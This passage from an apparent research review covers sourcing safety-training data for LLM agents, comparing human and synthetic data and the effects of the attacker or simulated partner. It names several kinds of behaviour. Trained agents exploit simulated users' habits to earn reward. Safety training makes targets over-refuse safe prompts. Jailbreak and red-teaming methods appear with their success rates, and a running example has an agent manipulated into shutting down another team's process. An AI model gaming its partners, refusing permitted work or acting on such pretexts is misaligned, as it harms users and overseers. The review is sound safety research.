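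Poor writing does little to make an agent's behavior less harmful. If the target in the running example shuts down another team's process, the harm is the same even if its explanation is badly written. The simple rate of harmful answers is therefore the better guide for agents, and human-written answers look risky by that measure.

All these scores come from a Llama model judging other Llama models, with no human check. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a judge can mistake incoherence for harm. They trained models on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers, after which the models often gave equally short, meaningless replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated many of these replies unsafe. Some of the 47% could be a similar error, although Schaffelder and Gatt used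 a different judge and the example they print is a long list of actual suggestions. The quality scores might also be biased against human style, since in a separate test their Llama judge rated human-written news summaries about one point lower than model-written ones.

Schaffelder and Gatt tested only Llama targets, trained them only with LoRA and used only single-turn conversations. Targets from other families might respond differently, particularly since the single-source data in every comparison also came from Llama.

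### Self-preference before and after training

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text when it acts as a judge. Schaffelder and Gatt's test of self-preference comes closer than any other in their study to measuring how a target treats text from different families. Four small models summarised 100 news articles, and each version of the 8B model then chose between pairs of summaries, with every pair shown in both orders. The score is the judge's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average preference for the other models' summaries, so 0 means no bias.

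| Training of the 8B judge | Self-preference |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.258 |
| Its own answers | 0.193 |
| Four models' answers | 0.159 |
| Human answers | −0.013 |

Training on several models' answers reduced the bias somewhat more than training on Llama's alone. But the same four models wrote both the summaries and the mixed training data, so the test can't show whether the judge would also have become fairer to a model family not represented in that data.

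The human-trained judge's preference for each source, including people, was between 0.49 and 0.51. A judge that chose at random would get the same result, so the lack of preference may reflect a loss of ability rather than a removal of bias. Training on human data had lowered the quality of this model's answers, and the researchers did not test whether its choices as a judge were correct.

The 70B judge's results are better evidence that human data reduces self-preference. After training on human answers, its self-preference score fell from 0.238 to 0.060, but it still had clear preferences, such as 0.68 for Qwen's summaries and 0.43 for those of Cohere's Command R+. It also still favoured model-written summaries over human ones, for which its preference was only 0.10. Self-preference and preference for model-written text therefore seem partly separate.

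### How much human text a dataset needs

Schaffelder and Gatt replaced all the answers at once, a much larger change than adding a few anchors. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied mixtures on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. They kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human examples with ones from GPT-3.5. On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped considerably over the last 10%. In datasets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

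People had written the test questions, so the human examples might have helped only because they shared quirks with the test. Ashok and May checked this by training on some fact-checking datasets and testing on another. Accuracy again fell as the synthetic share rose, so the benefit of human examples extended to unfamiliar datasets. However, those datasets were also human-written, and Ashok and May did not test on text from an unfamiliar model.

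Whether synthetic training data appears to help can depend on the test. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) varied the synthetic share of a classifier's training data from 0% to 90%. On a test with both ordinary and synthetic fake news, the F1 score rose from 0.529 to 0.695. On ordinary fake news alone, which the classifier was meant to catch, performance dropped sharply once the synthetic share exceeded 10%. Conversely, human-written anchors could make a target safer with people without changing its behaviour towards unseen models. A developer would miss this if all the test requests came from people.

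Li and colleagues mixed one generator's output with other text and measured how strongly GPT-4o and Gemini, as judges, each favoured the Mistral model trained on its own output. The favouritism grew with the generator's share of the data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. They found no small share of human text that removed most of this favouritism.

This is consistent with the fact-checking result. A few human examples can supply kinds of question that the generator never produces, and the target may need to see only a few of each. But if 97.5% of the requests still sound like Llama's, 125 human ones will hardly change the dominant style. Anchors are therefore more promising for filling gaps in content than for hiding a family signature.

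Studies of other kinds of training differ on the best share of synthetic data. For pretraining, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, while *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found an optimum of about 30% for one type of rephrased web text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested shares of up to 50% and found that larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share that smaller ones did.

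The size of the dataset also matters. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human and synthetic examples for text classification in several languages. The two were about equally useful up to 100 examples, but beyond that human data kept improving the results while synthetic data levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% for widely used languages and up to 10% for languages with less text available. A developer who compares the two sources in a small pilot could easily miss the benefit of human text.

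### Human requests and model-written replies

Research on toxicity is the closest parallel to the requests in the running example. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) studied detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence politely without changing its meaning. They had Llama, Qwen and Cogito models make neutral sentences offensive, then trained a smaller model to turn the offensive versions back into the originals. The synthetic text was therefore the smaller model's input, just as the requests are the target model's input in the running example.

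The smaller model was tested on human-written offensive sentences, with a score that combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. It scored 0.481 after training on human-written data, and 0.428 to 0.459, depending on the generator, after training on synthetic offensive versions of the same dataset's neutral sentences. Scores were much lower (0.322 to 0.362) when the generators started from negative reviews, partly because adding insults to already negative text often distorted its meaning.

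Pletenev and colleagues blame the generators' narrow vocabulary. One Qwen model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, more than twice the count for the most common one in the human data. But the number of different insults does not fully explain the results. The larger Llama model's version of the neutral sentences contained the fewest different insults, 293 compared with 390 in the human data. Yet the model trained on it left 37 different insults in its test output, close to the 34 left after training on human data. A model trained on one set of reviews rewritten by Qwen, which contained 386 different insults, did slightly worse and left 40.

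They also cite an earlier experiment by Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) that reversed the roles, with people writing the offensive sentences and a language model writing the polite versions. The results were comparable to those with fully human data, so in this task human text was useful mainly as input to the model. If the same holds for safety data, people should write some of the requests and a model should write the replies.

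That division also avoids the damage that human-written answers did to Llama's safeguards. It fits the experience of developers at Bilibili, whose small model refused too often after training on human-written refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) goes further and has the target model rewrite a safety dataset's reasoning and responses before training on them. This is meant to preserve the model's reasoning ability by keeping the training text close to what it would write itself.

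None of these studies varies the share of human-written requests in a safety dataset and then measures refusals towards an unseen model. The case for human-written requests therefore rests on results from human-written tests in fact checking and detoxification.

### Cost and coverage

Ashok and May estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They fitted a curve of the form

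$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

to the performance $y$ of models trained on $x$ synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples, measured the new performance $y^*$, and calculated the size of a purely synthetic dataset that would do as well:

$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

The median number of extra synthetic examples was 16,905 for WANLI and 237 for FEVER, both fact-checking datasets, and 6,006 for ROPES and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA, both question-answering datasets. One human example was therefore worth about 85 synthetic ones on WANLI, just over one on FEVER, 30 on ROPES and 185 on FairyTaleQA.

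Human examples are cheaper when the ratio of the human price to the synthetic price is below these figures. If a human example cost two dollars and a synthetic one cost a cent (invented prices), the ratio would be 200, and adding synthetic data would be cheaper on all four datasets. But the logarithmic curve may not hold for very large datasets. Ashok and May think the highest estimates mean that human data can sometimes enable performance that synthetic data would never reach.

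Human text is cheaper when people have already written it for another purpose. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used 278,000 German political comments from TikTok to train hate-speech classifiers. Classifiers trained on labels from language models outperformed those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The saving came only from replacing human annotators, because people had still written the comments. However, some of the models flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, and a developer would need human checks to notice such errors.

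There is no comparable stock of human-written messages between agents. The nearest substitutes are probably support tickets and workplace chats in which people ask administrators to stop a process or change a setting. These could supply pretexts that models seldom invent, such as a vague reference to an agreement made last week. *PersonaHate* (2026) presents a method for generating hate speech to train classifiers, but it still recommends keeping human-written datasets because they capture social context and the norms of particular platforms, which are hard to reproduce in synthetic text.

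A developer with too few human examples for training can still use them to select synthetic ones. *Fence* (2026) builds small models that screen the inputs and outputs of other models, using one language model to generate examples and another to try to tell them apart from real ones. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) also describes choosing synthetic examples by their similarity to real data. Both methods make the training text more like what the system will encounter in use, provided the real examples come from that setting. For an agent that mostly deals with other agents, making every request sound more human could make the training text less like what it will encounter.

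### Human text on both sides of the label

Anchors can also introduce source-label leakage. Suppose the developer in the running example has 10,000 requests, half proper and half improper, and people wrote 500 of the proper ones. The target should answer every human-written request, so it may learn to comply with any request that sounds human-written. Style is a weaker cue in the other 9,500 requests, since 5,000 of them (53%) are improper. The target could therefore do well in a test where all its partners are agents, even if it had become easy to manipulate for people and for any model that writes like a person.

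A developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake by taking improper requests from public jailbreak collections, which contain many prompts written by people, and generating the proper requests with a model. The target model could then learn to refuse human-written requests in general.

Dividing the 500 anchors equally between proper and improper requests removes this cue. Having the same people write both versions of each scenario would be better still, for example one where the reporting agent asks to stop its own process and one where it asks to stop another team's. Otherwise the target might learn to tell the two halves apart by their authors or by the kind of document they came from.

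## Widening the source of attacks used in safety training

A developer can vary the kinds of training request as well as who writes them. In the running example, a single Llama model could write one request citing a deadline, another claiming a manager's approval and a third describing the shutdown as a drill. Adversarial training does something similar for harmful requests in general, training a target model to refuse jailbreaks and other attacks. Researchers then test the model on attack types missing from training. These experiments mostly vary the attack's strategy, and rarely the family of the model that generates it.

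### The same training with two sets of attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained the same target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two sets of attacks. One set came from a Hermes 4 model trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The model reworded harmful requests and earned a reward when the target's answer was detailed and fulfilled the original request. It saw no examples of known jailbreaks, so it had to find its own strategies. The other set came from PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's refusals.

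The training procedure was identical. The target first practised refusing the attacks under reinforcement learning, then went through supervised fine-tuning, mostly on its own best refusals, with ordinary questions and helpful answers mixed in. The researchers measured harm with the StrongREJECT score,

$$\text{SR} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores 0 and a fully convincing, specific answer scores 1. Unlike an attack success rate, the score gives a vague harmful answer less weight than a detailed one.

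The table shows the mean score before and after training on Hermes's attacks, for 100 harmful requests from each of two datasets.

| Attack type | How it works | BeaverTails | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Revises a prompt after refusals | 0.629 to 0.451 | 0.705 to 0.565 |
| TAP | Searches a tree of revisions | 0.575 to 0.310 | 0.501 to 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 0.618 to 0.304 | 0.509 to 0.128 |
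| PAP | Uses persuasion techniques | 0.472 to 0.241 | 0.646 to 0.298 |
| Translation | Uses languages with little training text | 0.091 to 0.079 | 0.040 to 0.115 |

Training on Hermes's attacks reduced the overall mean by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272, while training on PAIR's attacks reduced it by only 28.6%. The PAIR-trained target resisted PAIR well but did much worse against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. These averages understate the difference on unfamiliar attacks because they include PAIR, which was new only to the Hermes-trained target. Without PAIR, the reduction is about 51% for the Hermes-trained target and probably below 28.6% for the PAIR-trained one.

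Markasserithodi and colleagues wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would have worked, but their comparison with PAIR can't do that because PAIR's attacks are all of one type. A mixture of attacks from several older methods might have done as well as reinforcement learning. The PAIR and reinforcement learning attacks may also have come from different models, in which case both the generator and the strategy changed.

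Some of the improvement may come from refusing too much. Every reworded request in the training data called for a refusal, while the ordinary questions came from Alpaca, a set of plain instructions. Hermes's rewordings had converged on fictional and role-play framings, so the target could learn to refuse any request framed that way, which is a form of source-label leakage. The target refused none of 100 new Alpaca questions. But on XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal, it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts, and 8% of those about harmless events in games or fiction. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists 90.8% for the same Llama model without this training. The target's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Testing the PAIR-trained target on the same safe prompts would show how much of its disadvantage comes from refusing less readily.

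*CHASE* leaves open how different two attacks must be before training on one stops helping against the other, but *Antares-Smaug* (2026) offers some evidence. Training on one template for inserting a misleading sentence into a text cut that template's success by 22.1 percentage points, compared with a control trained on the same amount of extra unaltered data. Success fell by 17.9 points for another template and by 30.0 for three unseen kinds of inserted sentence. It fell by only 2.2 points for attacks with unusual characters and by 0.5 for attacks that altered descriptions. By analogy, the target in the running example might learn little more from ten versions of the deadline pretext than from one.

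### Fitting the attacks and covering the distribution

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ask why models that withstand elaborate attacks can still give way to a simple rephrasing. They start from the robust risk,

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the real distribution of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, $\delta$ is a small change to the prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training can fall short in two ways. It may fail to find the worst change $\delta$ to each training prompt, so the target refuses the prompt but not a close variant. Or the training prompts may represent $q$ badly, so the target never sees whole regions of what people or models really write. In the running example, a target with the first problem refuses a deadline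 request but gives in when a few words change. A target with the second has never met a claim of a manager's approval.

Earlier methods mostly address the first problem. Continuous adversarial training, for example, alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Hu and colleagues add prompts from LLaDA, a diffusion language model. It can fill in any missing part of a text, not just the end, so it can generate many different prompts for a given response. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training set and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model. They call the combination distributional adversarial training.

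The table shows attack success rates for Llama3-8B on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench. In the last column, a behaviour counts as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. MixAT is an earlier method that combines optimised text attacks with changes to the model's internal numbers.

| Training | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
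| Continuous only | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| MixAT | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Distributional (both) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The two single-method rows show that each method fails where the other does well, which supports the idea that there are two separate problems. Combining the methods reduced both problems. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours after distributional training, compared with 75% after MixAT.

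However, the advantage over MixAT comes from an attack that uses the same diffusion method as the training data. For Llama3-8B, the other four attacks' success rates against MixAT add up to 10%, so together they broke at most 10% of behaviours. For distributional training, that limit is 18%, and PAIR alone broke 8%. The test behaviours came from a different dataset than the training behaviours, but the diffusion method was the same, so this test can't measure the gap between familiar and held-out generators.

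Using more prompts per behaviour lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the rate was 61%, so training on one strong attack protected the target better than training on 16 weak ones. A developer who adds families or pretexts to a dataset should therefore check that the added requests can get the target to comply. The method also increased refusals of safe prompts. Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of those in XSTest after training, down from 66.0%.

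Hu and colleagues prove a bound on what the diffusion prompts can achieve:

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on the diffusion model's prompts, $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the average distance between those prompts and the real ones for the same response. An agent's real prompts are the ones its future partners will write. If LLaDA tends to produce certain wordings or pretexts, $\varepsilon$ is larger, and a developer can't measure $\varepsilon$ before knowing the partners.

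### Whether one attacker can stay varied

Reinforcement learning found useful attacks in *CHASE*, but it can also make an attacker repeat whatever works. Tava (2026) tracked this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using three runs with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender (the target model). In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice, rewarding it only for success, and then trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks.

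To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours and converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates, the share of variety retained is

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as before training.

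| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Variety retained after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Variety retained after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attacker lost more than a third of its variety while becoming far more successful against the original defender. Some of the loss occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava ended training after seeing interim results, which makes the intervals around these figures somewhat optimistic, but all three runs moved in the same direction.

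The attacker's strategies also changed during training. Hypothetical or fictional framings accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes and 63.2% of the 5,616 successes near the end of training. The final mix varied between runs. These framings accounted for 79% of the final successes in Run 1 and 32% in Run 3, where three other strategies accounted for between 17% and 30% each. Pooling attacks from several runs of one model might therefore recover some variety without adding another model family.

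Tava did not test whether the narrower attacks produced a weaker defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), whose earlier finding Tava set out to reproduce, suspect in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that narrower attacks do weaken the defender. After training with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker, their defender answered 4.7% of requests harmfully on HarmBench, a standard test, but 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks unlike the attacker's. Two techniques that keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random made its attacks little or no more varied. An attacker can vary its words and still use the same plot, and style randomization has the same weakness.

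Other results show that narrowing is not inevitable. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that trained attackers produced more varied attacks than the untrained model. The timing of the measurement may matter, because variety in two of Tava's runs first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value. In *CHASE*, three cycles of attack and defence did not exhaust the benefit, and the reduction in the mean StrongREJECT score reached 76.0%.

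Yu and colleagues reward the attacker directly for using neglected strategies. They divide attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. An attack gets a higher reward if it makes the distribution of attacks over these cells more even. Late in training, their attacker had used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for the attacker from *MAGIC* (2026), a similar method without this reward.

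Coverage exaggerates the difference, because a cell counts even if the attacker used it only once. The entropy $H$ of the distribution accounts for frequency, and $e^H$ is the number of equally common cells that would give the same entropy. By my calculation from the published entropies, this is about 32 cells for Yu and colleagues' attacker and 29 for *MAGIC*'s. The stored attacks that the defender also trained on were spread much more evenly, equivalent to about 74 cells. So one generator can supply a broad dataset if the developer keeps old attacks and balances them by strategy. However, people chose the list of strategies, and a single model still wrote every version.

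### Diversity of strategy and diversity of family

Training against a broader set of strategies seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. The defender trained by Yu and colleagues had a lower average attack success rate than *MAGIC*'s defender across six automated attack settings from outside its training. The difference was 4.3 to 11.3 points, depending on the target model. Their method also retrains the defender on stored attacks so that it doesn't forget them, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to variety.

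Even this defender resisted the attacker it had trained with better than it resisted that attacker's untrained version. Against four other models, the trained attacker succeeded with 67.7% of 600 harmful requests on average, compared with 33.5% for the untrained version. Against the defender, the trained attacker succeeded with 5.3% and the untrained version with 10.3%. With 600 requests, a five-point difference is about three standard errors. The defender had therefore adapted to its partner's particular attacks and was more vulnerable to a different strategy, even from the same model family.

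None of these training experiments changes the attacker's model family while keeping its strategies the same. They show that coverage matters, but a developer might get that coverage from more pretexts, more attack methods or more families. *AnchorRep* (2026) requires a defence to hold against attacks built on unseen source models, but it trains on no attack text, so it can't compare training on one source with training on several.

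*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the attacker's model family. In its simulations, one agent tried to obtain private information held by another. GPT-4.1-mini ran both agents, and a language model alternately improved the attacker's and the defender's written instructions. Zhang and Yang then gave the same attack instructions to other models. They scored leaks from 0%, when nothing leaked, to 100%, when everything leaked in the defender's first action.

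| Model running the attacking agent | Final attack, earlier defence | Final attack, final defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 32.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 1.3% |

The final defence worked at least as well against the three models from outside the GPT-4.1 series. Those models were also weaker attackers under the earlier defence, so proportional reductions are a fairer comparison. These were 83% for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen, 93% for Gemini and 95% for gpt-oss.

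Changing the attack strategy had a much larger effect. The earlier defence had held leaks to 2.5% against the previous attack instructions, but the final instructions raised them to 42.2% with the same model on both sides. This comparison favours strategy, because the search for new instructions targeted the earlier defence's weaknesses, while nobody searched for attacks that suited Qwen or Gemini. The defence was also a written instruction to verify identities, which applies to any sender. A refusal learned from examples might not carry over to new model families as well.

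## Agents trained with one simulated partner and tested with another

Zhang and Yang tested a written instruction as a defence against several attacking models. An agent can also learn to deal with a partner through reinforcement learning, over thousands of conversations. Researchers can then swap in a different partner and see how much of the learning carries over. These experiments come closest to testing an unseen partner. The partner is usually a simulated user, a language model that plays a customer or someone else who needs help, because hiring people for that many conversations would be slow and expensive.

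### How an agent learns its partner's habits

In a typical task, the simulated user knows the goal, such as exchanging a desk lamp for the cheapest one in stock, and the agent has the shop's rules and database tools. They take turns until the user ends the conversation or they reach a limit. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write the quantity that training increases as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_{\theta,\phi}(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(c,\tau)\big]$$

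where $c$ is a task, $\tau$ a whole conversation and $R$ its reward. Leaving out the tools, the probability of a conversation is

$$P_{\theta,\phi}(\tau \mid c) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\; u_\phi(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

The agent $\pi_\theta$ responds to the conversation so far, $H_t$, with a reply $y_t$, and the simulated user $u_\phi$ answers with $x_{t+1}$. Training changes only the agent's weights $\theta$, but the simulated user's habits help determine which conversations take place, and so which of the agent's replies earn a reward.

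A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the agent's tokens more likely in attempts with a positive score and less likely in the others. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successes score about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Suppose the agent asked "Anything else I should know?" in both successes, and this simulated user always answers that question by listing every remaining detail. Training then makes the agent more likely to ask it, although a real customer might just say no.

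Under reinforcement learning, the agent's replies influence what the simulated partner says next, so the agent can learn which replies expose a weakness it can exploit. The danger in supervised fine-tuning is different because the partner's messages are fixed in advance. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives an example of such a weakness in simulated users that agree with the agent's mistakes. If the reward depends on the user's approval, the agent can earn it without completing the task.

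### A predictable partner and falling success with another model

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in customer-service tasks. A program sets the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one and penalising attempts to break the rules, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The agent can still exploit the simulated user, for example with phrasings that draw out extra hints.

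The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. They then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and then with GPT-4.1. The paper plots the results as curves without stating the scores, so the table describes the shapes of the curves.

| Temperature of the training user | Reward during training | Success with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Success with GPT-4.1 |
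|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rises faster | Stays high | Rises, then falls |
| 1.0 | Lower | Stays stable | Stable or improving, and eventually higher than at 0.1 |

In the retail tasks, the low-temperature agent's success with GPT-4.1 peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The later steps overfit the agent to DeepSeek, its training partner, by teaching it something that helped with DeepSeek but hurt with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 were simply a more difficult user, the agent would have scored lower with it throughout, not started to fall partway through training. If training had damaged the agent in general, its success with DeepSeek would have fallen too. A developer who watched only the training reward would have kept training past the peak.

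Lowering the temperature makes the simulated user more predictable. Dividing a model's raw token scores by the temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$. If the user opens its reply with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.5. At 0.1, the ratio becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the user says "yes" 98% of the time. A trick that depends on that "yes" then works almost every time, so the agent learns it quickly.

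Raising the temperature is an easy way to randomize style, and it helped here. Judging by Sun and colleagues' test with Llama, a temperature of 1.0 probably did little to hide DeepSeek's family signature, but it varied DeepSeek's reactions enough that the agent could not rely on a single one. For an agent trained in conversation, how predictable the partner's reactions are may therefore matter more than whether a classifier could identify the partner.

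The experiment is small, with apparently one training run at each temperature and GPT-4.1 as the only unfamiliar user. Zeng and colleagues also infer the exploitation from the curves and don't show conversations in which it happened. They describe temperature as only a first step and recommend, but didn't test, using several models as users, varied personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

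The best *LOGIGEN* agent completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the Qwen model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both its training and that test, so the benchmark could miss overfitting to that simulated user. Testing with a user model from another family during training would reveal such overfitting early. However, a developer who uses that model to decide when to stop training would need a model from yet another family for the final test.

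### Replacing GPT-5.5 with a more realistic user

Phan and colleagues kept a single training partner but made it behave more like a person. Models such as GPT-5.5 learn to be helpful and explicit, and they tend to stay that way when told to play a customer. One GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tasks on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, when real people played the users, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading commercial models did. An agent that trains with such simulated users practices on conversations that are too easy.

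MIMESIS-9B is a 9-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.5 that only simulates users. It first learned to predict the person's next message in a large collection of human conversations with assistants. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people also recorded why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour when they suited the situation, such as withholding a preference, adding requirements late or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

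The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 100 steps, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and one with MIMESIS-9B. They then tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with.

| User in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 | +4.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 | +1.46 |
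| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | 29.73 | +3.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 | +4.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | 28.21 | +3.70 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 | +2.17 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | 29.27 | +3.59 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 | +3.71 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 | +4.28 |
| Mean | 26.10 | 29.54 | +3.43 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged about 18.5 with the same nine users. Training with GPT-5.5 added 7.6 points, and training with MIMESIS-9B added 11.0, a gain about 45% larger. Other researchers released the four simulators at the bottom of the list, and some may share a base model with MIMESIS-9B. The result doesn't depend on them, since the agent also improved with all five commercial models.

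Every row compares the same two trained agents, so the nine results are not independent confirmations, and a second training run could shift all nine differences at once. The overall score isn't the plain mean of the eight environments' published scores, so it must involve some weighting. The scores for each environment are more informative, and the next table averages them over the nine test users. The PersuadeGym average omits Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user there. The environments use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

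| Environment | Used in training | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Yes | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| TurtleGym | Yes | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| FunctionGym | Yes | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| TauGym | Yes | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| PersuadeGym | Yes | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| IntentionGym | No | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |
| TelepathyGym | No | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
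| SearchGym | No | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |

MIMESIS-9B's advantage is large in three environments and small or absent in the others. In TauGym, which is based on τ-bench and most closely resembles an agent's work in a company, the advantage is only about 1.4 points.

The most worrying result is in PersuadeGym, where the agent practised with GPT-5.5 and then did worse than the untrained model with each of the eight other users. This looks like the overfitting in *LOGIGEN*, in which an agent learns what works on one partner and loses some of its general ability. However, Phan and colleagues don't report how the agent did with GPT-5.5 itself, so readers can't calculate the gap between seen and unseen partners. If the agent had become worse at persuading GPT-5.5 too, the cause would be something else, such as interference from the other environments.

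The results show no sign that a shared model family helped. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 0.8 points higher with GPT-5.6, which comes from the same developer, than it did on average with the other eight users. The difference was 1.8 points for the agent trained with MIMESIS-9B and 1.0 for the untrained model, so GPT-5.6 seems to be a slightly easier user for all three.

Changing the training method while keeping the same partner also improved the results. Before each message, MIMESIS-9B writes a private thought that the agent never sees. Phan and colleagues had another model turn these thoughts and the user's next messages into short notes on how the agent could have replied better. During training, they gave extra weight to the tokens that the agent would have been more likely to produce if it had read the notes. This raised the mean from 29.54 to 31.09, and results improved for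 all nine users.

### Whether realism explains the improvement

GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS-9B differ in size, developer and training, so Phan and colleagues' comparison can't show that realism made the difference. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of realism better in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, because they built all the simulators in their main comparison from the same Qwen model.

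For the simplest simulator, the researchers prompted the model to play a user. Another version opened each conversation with a real person's first message and let the model continue. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The last was a copy of the model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained one small assistant with each simulator, then tested every assistant with every simulator. Language models scored the conversations, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

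| User in the test | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real opening messages | Trained with random personas | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
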